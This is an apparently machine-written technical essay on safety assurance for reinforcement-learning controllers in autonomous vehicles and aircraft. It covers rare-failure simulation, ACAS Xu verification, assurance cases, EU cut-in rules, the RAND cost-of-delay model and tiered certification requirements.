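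Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a simulated car drives into a construction closure, engineers can check on a test track whether the real car does the same, even if the simulation doesn't predict accident rates accurately.

### Searching for rare failures

A developer who trusts the simulator can estimate a low accident rate without billions of runs by making dangerous situations more common and correcting for this afterwards. The method is importance sampling. If P(x) is the real probability of a situation x and Q(x) its probability in the test, then

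P(crash) = average over test runs of [ 1 if the run has a crash, otherwise 0 ] × P(x)/Q(x)

Suppose that a certain dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and that the policy crashes in one cut-in out of 1,000. The crash rate is then one in 100 million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce one crash. If every test run contains the cut-in, a crash occurs about once in 1,000 runs, and multiplying that rate by 1/100,000 gives the crash rate per trip.

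The method saves computing time, but it requires accurate values of P(x). If cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the estimate is three times too low. It also leaves out any kind of crash the test never produces.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses the first of these difficulties with a test that estimates a vehicle's crash rate in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers make human errors, and the researchers adjust how often they do so until each type of crash is about as frequent as in real statistics. The calculation assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which the paper calls a simplifying but necessary assumption. This assumption would fail for crashes that need two independent errors at once, because doubling the frequency of both errors would quadruple the crashes.

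*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to steer the simulated drivers. For a given scene, it looks up crashes that happened in similar circumstances and generates traffic that behaves accordingly. This should produce more believable dangers than random disturbances do, but records that come mainly from human drivers may contain few examples of mistakes that only a learned policy would make.

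Another approach is to let a program search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a second RL agent controls the disturbances and learns to make the system fail, preferably through a likely sequence of events. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) note that this method tends to find failures similar to those it has already found and can miss very sparse ones. They propose searching in a fast, crude simulator first and using the results to guide the search in a slow, accurate one.

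The results of a search can also be used in training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use many sampled runs of a trained policy to draw a strict boundary and a looser one around its safe states. A neural network then generates new states between the boundaries, where safety is uncertain, and the policy trains on them. This narrows the range within which the violation probability must lie. The guarantee assumes that runs during training are representative of runs in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, but it is the hardest part of the claim to justify for a car that moves from a simulator to a city.

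### Proving properties of a network: ACAS X

Formal verification checks a property for every input in a stated range instead of a sample. The best-known example for a learned controller comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid each other in the air. Baheri and colleagues note that its designers modelled the problem as a Markov decision process. In outline, they built the system as follows:

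1. Write a model of how two aircraft move and how pilots respond to advice, with probabilities for each.
2. Assign a high cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerts and changes of advice.
3. Calculate the expected total cost of every piece of advice in every state, working backwards from the end of the encounter.
4. Store the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advice with the lowest expected cost.

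The designers supplied the model and nothing learned by trial and error, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but it produces the same kind of policy, with the same weakness. The policy minimises an average, so if alerts are penalised too heavily, the optimal table allows a few more collisions in exchange for fewer alerts. In 2015, researchers compared an early version of the system with regions where they had proved that a given piece of advice was safe, and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the proof.

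The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, had a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks only approximate the table, so even complete confidence in the table would not justify the same confidence in the networks.

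In 2017, a Stanford team used a program called Reluplex to check the networks. One property they checked was, roughly, that the network never chooses "no alert" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. The method relies on the simple form of the units in these networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

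For a network with a single unit, y = 2 × max(0, x − 1), we can prove that y never exceeds 4 when x is between 0 and 3. If x is at most 1, the unit outputs zero, so y is 0. If x is above 1, y = 2(x − 1), which is at most 4. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex made the problem manageable by splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. It proved many of the properties, ran out of time on some, and found inputs that violated others. Newer programs are much faster and can handle larger networks.

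A proved property covers one decision by the network, not the whole encounter. To show that the aircraft never collide, engineers also have to model how both move after each decision. The proof covers only properties that someone thought to write down.

The properties to be proved are much easier to write down for ACAS Xu than for most cars. "Straight ahead" can be defined as a range of angles, but nobody has a formula for all the camera images that contain a pedestrian. Size also makes proof difficult. Baheri and colleagues consider formal methods intractable for the large, continuous design spaces of autonomous aircraft in general. Engineers could state useful properties for Gigaflow's driving policy because it receives positions instead of images. But the policy has hundreds of inputs, and its three main layers alone have ten times as many units as an ACAS Xu network.

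### An assurance case for a learned vehicle

An assurance case has to combine these kinds of evidence and make their gaps visible. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) does this with 17 questions that developers must answer with supporting evidence. One question asks whether the system can detect situations outside its training. A developer working on small drones replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this", then assumed that the drone would already have such a detector. A reviewer reading that answer would know to ask for evidence of the detector.

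Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present a fuller procedure, AMLAS-RL. It adapts an existing method for assurance cases about machine learning and has six stages:

1. Describe the system and its operating domain, and derive safety requirements.
2. Translate them into requirements for the learned policy.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
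4. Design the reward, train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Have an independent team verify the policy.
6. Integrate the policy into the full system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and a failure sends the developers back to an earlier stage. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the policy. This partly answers Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection that developers may overfit their system to scenario tests.

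Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The safety requirements are a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching the goal before the vehicle's energy runs out, no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a probability of at most 0.1 of hitting the obstacle.

The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 runs. The verification team then made 500 runs from random positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to build a simplified probabilistic model and analysed it with a program called a model checker.

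| Measure | Required | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed every test except the runs that began near the obstacle, where it failed the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore don't deploy it and recommend a return to stage 3. The random tests had not revealed this weakness in one part of the operating domain, and the verification team found it by deliberately testing there.

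A measured success rate of 60.8% over 500 runs passes the test, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 65%, so the result doesn't establish that it is at least 60%. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since a true rate of up to 64% could produce a measured rate of 57.6% over 250 runs. A convincing pass would require many more runs or a policy with a success rate well above 60%.

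The second requirement also changes meaning between its wording and the tests. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, which sounds like a limit on every mission, but the test results give only the average. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions with 30 or 40.

The paper contains two slips that an independent reviewer should catch. Its printed formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward function subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle ten points for each collision. The results suggest that the experiments used the intended versions.

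The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it does not address simulator validity. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation, and they would then have to argue that the simulator is accurate enough.

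## The argument about which safety properties driving and flight need

Someone who has to decide whether a learned vehicle may go into service can't demand every notion of safety at once. The case for demanding more than a low average rests on six premises:

1. The worst harms are irreversible and come in rare single events.
2. Manufacturers seek approval before they expose the public, and for a whole operating domain.
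3. A limit on an average doesn't restrict such events unless it is close to zero and someone has verified it.
4. Tail measures such as CVaR help only where training samples the tail.
5. Worst-case guarantees hold only under assumptions.
6. Those assumptions sometimes fail.

The proposed conclusion is that a vehicle needs safety limits at every step, with a worst-case guarantee under stated assumptions, a backup that can bring it to a safe condition when an assumption fails, and a statistical bound on the remaining risk. Every premise is open to objection, as is the claim that deployment should wait for any of these protections.

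### Rare and irreversible harm

Societies accept irreversible harm from cars and weigh it against the benefits of driving. A planner who does the same can add up deaths and accept one more in one place if it prevents two elsewhere. On this view, irreversibility makes a crash worse but doesn't rule out averaging.

Courts don't excuse negligence because of a good overall safety record. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a driver who runs a red light drunk and causes a crash is guilty even after 40 years of perfect driving. Unless legislators made an exception, a computer driver that halved road deaths would also get no allowance for a death caused by its negligent driving.

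Another reply doesn't depend on the law. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update, or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes within hours. Human drivers rarely fail together like this. A good record on unrelated crashes is weak evidence about such clusters. The first premise mentions only single events, so if anything it understates the problem.

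### Approval before exposure

The second premise fits aviation, and driving in countries that approve vehicle types, better than it fits driving in the United States. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator's main tool is a recall, often after many complaints. A developer there can begin in one district with safety drivers and expand as the record improves, without covering a large operating domain in advance.

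Gradual expansion is a sensible way to find failures common enough to appear in a small fleet. But each new city or type of road brings conditions for which the developer has no record. Waymo's cars already had an excellent crash record when they drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The premise therefore still applies in the United States, but separately to each expansion, and the developer makes most of the decisions.

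### Averages and tails

One objection to the third premise is that aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is itself an average, and that a designer can turn a cost budget into a limit on the probability of a crash by choosing the cost signal properly. The objection is right that an average can express such a limit, but verifying that a system meets the limit is harder. If two independent aircraft pumps each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, engineers can multiply these to find that both fail in that hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates, so the remaining option is direct testing, which would require three billion hours without a failure.

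Developers can answer the fourth premise with importance sampling, but this doesn't help with hazards missing from the simulator. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) similarly criticises industry standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards and for keeping assumptions from vehicles that people supervise. Driverless vehicles lack the protection of a person who can deal with hazards the engineers didn't foresee.

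### Guarantees that rest on assumptions

Proofs, road tests and simulations all depend on assumptions. The advantage of a proof is that its assumptions are written down, so engineers can check them one at a time.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already contain requirements of this conditional form. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

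v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's braking rate (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 s it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 s it needs to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, this comes to 1.64 s, or a gap of about 27 m. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

The rules for pedestrians are similar. In towns and on rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A manufacturer may use other assumptions if it documents them and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

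The cut-in requirement applies in all environmental conditions. On ice, a car that can brake at only 1 m/s² would need 8.6 s instead of 1.64 s. The manufacturer would have to exclude ice from the operating domain or justify different values.

A sceptic may ask what a guarantee is worth if it lapses in exactly the situations that cause accidents. Its value is that it changes what engineers have to measure. If the proof rules out harm while all its assumptions hold, then

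P(harm) = P(an assumption fails) × P(harm, given that an assumption has failed)

Suppose a developer records 30,000 hours of traffic in which no assumption fails. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is then below 10⁻⁴ per hour. The developer also stages 3,000 such failures on a test track or in simulation, and the backup prevents harm every time, so the probability that a failure leads to harm is below 10⁻³. Multiplying the two bounds gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, the EU's indicative figure for deaths, with at least 90% confidence. Establishing that rate by direct testing would take 30 million hours.

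This calculation uses all three parts of the proposed conclusion. The guarantee removes harm under normal assumptions, the backup reduces harm when those assumptions fail, and statistics bound the remaining harm. But the calculation depends on staged failures resembling real ones, and on engineers noticing when an assumption fails in the recorded traffic. They can easily find cases where the car in front braked harder than expected, but an object that every sensor missed leaves no trace in the recording. Perception therefore remains the weakest part of the argument.

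### Judging vehicles only by their outcomes

A rival view is that only measured harm matters, so a car without a safety proof is better than a car with one if it hurts fewer people. Guarantees can also draw attention away from harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that are involved in twice as many rear-end crashes as human-driven cars, always because another vehicle hits them from behind. None of the crashes would count as the robotaxis' fault, and the robotaxis could satisfy RSS throughout. A measured crash rate would reveal the problem if it included crashes that were other drivers' fault.

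Deaths are too rare for this approach to work before release. Koopman and Widen cite figures of one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries, but it came from operating on public roads.

The comparison also depends on the human baseline. A new robotaxi may have automatic emergency braking, while the average American car is about 12 years old and often lacks it. If emergency braking makes the robotaxi much safer and the computer driver makes it slightly less safe, the robotaxi would still beat the national average, even though it would be safer with the computer driver turned off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

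A low total of deaths can also hide a pattern. In one of their invented cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death occurs because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. In another example, quoted from earlier research, 1,000 fewer car occupants die but 100 more pedestrians do.

Someone who cares only about the number of deaths can accept the second case, since 900 fewer people die. The objection to it is about fairness, and more data won't settle the disagreement. But in the stop-sign case, the manufacturer could presumably fix the fault and save more lives, so the total number of deaths is a poor reason to leave the fault alone, even for someone who cares only about that number.

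Koopman and Widen think an automated car's outcome rates must be at least as good as a comparable human driver's, but they don't consider this sufficient. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman described acceptable safety as satisfying several constraints rather than optimising one formula. In reinforcement learning, this favours a separate limit for each harm over a single reward that combines them.

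### The cost of waiting

Strict requirements can cost lives if they delay vehicles that are safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, modelled this in 2017. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
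| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. The summary of the full report in Urbanism Next's *The Enemy of Good* adds that waiting for large safety gains did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions explored. Anyone who wants stronger evidence before release therefore has to count the people human drivers kill in the meantime. The objection is much weaker for airliners, because human crews have so few accidents that a delay would lead to few deaths.

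However, RAND explains that the model works out the consequences of whatever the user assumes. It doesn't predict how fast people will buy automated cars or how fast the cars will improve. The results depend heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Self-play in simulation, as in Gigaflow, makes it somewhat more plausible, although Waymo's trouble with construction closures became apparent on real freeways.

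The model also compares levels of performance without addressing how much evidence is needed to establish them. A regulator who agrees to admit cars that are 10% safer than people still has to find out which cars are that safe. If the human rate is one death per 74 million miles, showing a 10% improvement with 95% confidence would take roughly 18 billion miles, during which the cars would be involved in about 220 deaths. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car reaches a given level of safety. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, partly because a backlash after a single crash could halt the whole industry.

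Requirements can also speed up deployment. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that a decade of predictions about widespread automated driving had failed to come true. He expects common rules to end this delay by giving manufacturers certainty.

The harm caused by delay is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, such as the target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. It is a weaker argument against requiring a conditional guarantee for a few severe hazards, especially if the guarantee reduces the test miles a developer needs.

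### Leaving safety to the monitor

If a verified monitor overrides every dangerous action, the policy it monitors arguably needs no guarantee of its own. This argument is sound because the induction proof for a Simplex switch works for any policy. The monitor can therefore provide the worst-case guarantee in the proposed conclusion.

But the policy still affects how often the monitor has to intervene. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 10,000 dangerous situations. A policy that gets into ten such situations an hour would then cause harm about once in 1,000 hours, while one that gets into a single such situation every 1,000 hours would cause harm about once in 10 million hours. This argument doesn't require the developer to prove anything about the policy, but the developer does have to measure how often the monitor intervenes. The developer has to measure this again after retraining,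 since the new policy may get into different kinds of danger that the monitor handles less well.

A monitor also protects only against the harms its designers defined. A collision monitor might not flag a car that drives slowly into an empty construction zone or stops in front of a fire station. Developers therefore also need evidence, such as test results, that the policy itself drives competently.

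### Differences between driving and flight

Worst-case assumptions are easier to justify in structured airspace than on the road. Air traffic controllers keep airliners far apart, and most of the disturbances are wind and equipment failures, for which engineers have physical limits and long records. On the road, the main disturbances are other people. Pedestrians can physically cross faster than 5 km/h, so regulators have to decide how much unusual behaviour a car must allow for. In this respect, a small drone flying between buildings is more like a car than an airliner.

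Cars have a simpler backup than aircraft because they can stop. But stopping is not always safe, as Koopman and Widen show with a crash based on a real robotaxi accident. An automated car was turning across a road at night and expected a speeding car in a turn-only lane to slow down and turn. When the other car drove straight on, the automated car made an emergency stop in its path, and the two collided. Stopping before the turn began would have been safer.

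An aircraft's backup controller has to keep the aircraft flying, possibly for an hour, and then land it. It has to be more capable than a car's and needs more evidence of its own, but what counts as success is clearer. The backup is therefore the most demanding part of the proposed conclusion for flight, while for driving it is the assumptions about other people.

The sectors also measure safety differently. A comparison with human drivers depends on which roads and drivers are chosen. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a car that drives only on the safest type could beat the state average without driving well. A fixed numerical target avoids this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour on aviation standards and airbags, and it is a hundred times stricter than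 the EU's indicative figure. But a target is useful only if someone can check whether it is met, and aviation doesn't apply its numerical target to software.

### Scaling the requirements to the danger

Not every learned controller needs all three safeguards. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) of Delft University of Technology propose four levels of requirements in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. A system's level depends on the worst foreseeable consequence and on how much the system decides without a person. For example, they rate attitude control as more critical than crew scheduling. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and an applicant in doubt should choose the stricter level. The table shows some of the requirements.

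| Level | Worst consequence | Training environment | Hazards | Changes to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Smaller margins, which a human operator can make up for | Applicant declares it a fair representation | Applicant declares that tests covered a fair number of cases | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Discomfort or injuries to a few people | Proven to be reasonably similar to real use | Extensive tests over the expected range | Extensive tests over the expected range |
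| B | Possible deaths | Closer match, with the main disturbances tested | Safeguards against rare events | New certification after retraining |
| A | Many deaths | Real but safe environment, or a high-fidelity simulator | Worst-case tests, and safeguards that predict danger and detect untested situations | New certification after any change |

At Level A, the policy must never take a forbidden action or pass through a temporary "bad" state on the way to a good one. The applicant also needs a contingency plan for undesirable actions. These requirements are close to the proposed conclusion because both include step-wise limits and a backup, but Ribeiro and colleagues ask for worst-case tests rather than the proof that the conclusion requires. Ribeiro and colleagues also set no acceptable failure rate.

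Some requirements are impossible to meet literally. At Levels A and B, a neural network may act only in combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. An aircraft's speed and position vary continuously, so it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. Someone would have to define how close a state must be to a tested one to count as tested. Level A also requires tests of all possible disturbances, which no one can list.

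Ribeiro and colleagues present the scheme as an initial framework and plan to try it on applications that are nearly finished. They don't discuss whether a policy behind a certified monitor could move to a lower level. Lowering the policy's level would be a practical way to account for the monitor, because developers could update the policy more freely while the monitor met the strictest requirements.

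### How the notions compare

The first table compares the notions of safety with regulators' six requirements for cars and aircraft. "Limit at every step" means a limit that holds with probability one in the training model.

| Demand | Average budget | Chance constraint | CVaR | Limit at every step | Worst-case guarantee | Recoverability with monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on single events | With a budget for each harm | With a limit for each harm | Partly | Yes | Yes | For harms the monitor checks |
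| Very low rates | Can state them, hard to verify | Can state them, hard to verify | Needs an equally rare tail | Only in the model | While assumptions hold | If monitor and backup are reliable |
| Validity over the operating domain | Only if split by condition | Only if split by condition | Partly | Simulated conditions | All permitted conditions | Where the backup works |
| Safe response to failure | No | No | No | No | If the proof includes failures | Yes |
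| Evidence before exposure | Many test runs | Many test runs | Many runs in the tail | Many test runs | Proof, plus evidence for assumptions | Proof or tests of monitor and backup |
| Renewed evidence after changes | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Repeat any proof about the policy | Keep the monitor's proof, measure interventions again |

The second table returns to policy A, which scrapes something on one trip in 100, and policy B, which has a fatal crash on one trip in a million. If trips are ten miles long, as the last row assumes, policy B would kill about seven times as often as American drivers do. Policy A would scrape something about 15 times as often as human drivers crashed in the San Francisco study cited by Gigaflow's developers, so A can be preferable to B without being safe enough for the road.

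| Notion and setting | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of at most 0.01 per trip | Accepted | Accepted |
| Separate budgets of 0.01 for scrapes and 10⁻⁷ for fatal crashes | Accepted | Rejected |
| Any contact on at most one trip in 1,000 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Harm of at most 1 on every trip | Accepted | Rejected |
| CVaR over the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over the worst 0.01% of trips | 1 | 100 |
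| Worst-case average harm, if B's crash rate may be five in a million | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| No fatal crash under any permitted condition | Accepted, if its contacts can never be fatal | Rejected, if its crash can occur under those conditions |
| At least a 98% chance of returning safely | Accepted | Accepted |
| Monitor and backup against fatal crashes | Scrapes continue | Safe if the monitor detects the danger in time |
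| At least as safe as human drivers | Rejected | Rejected |
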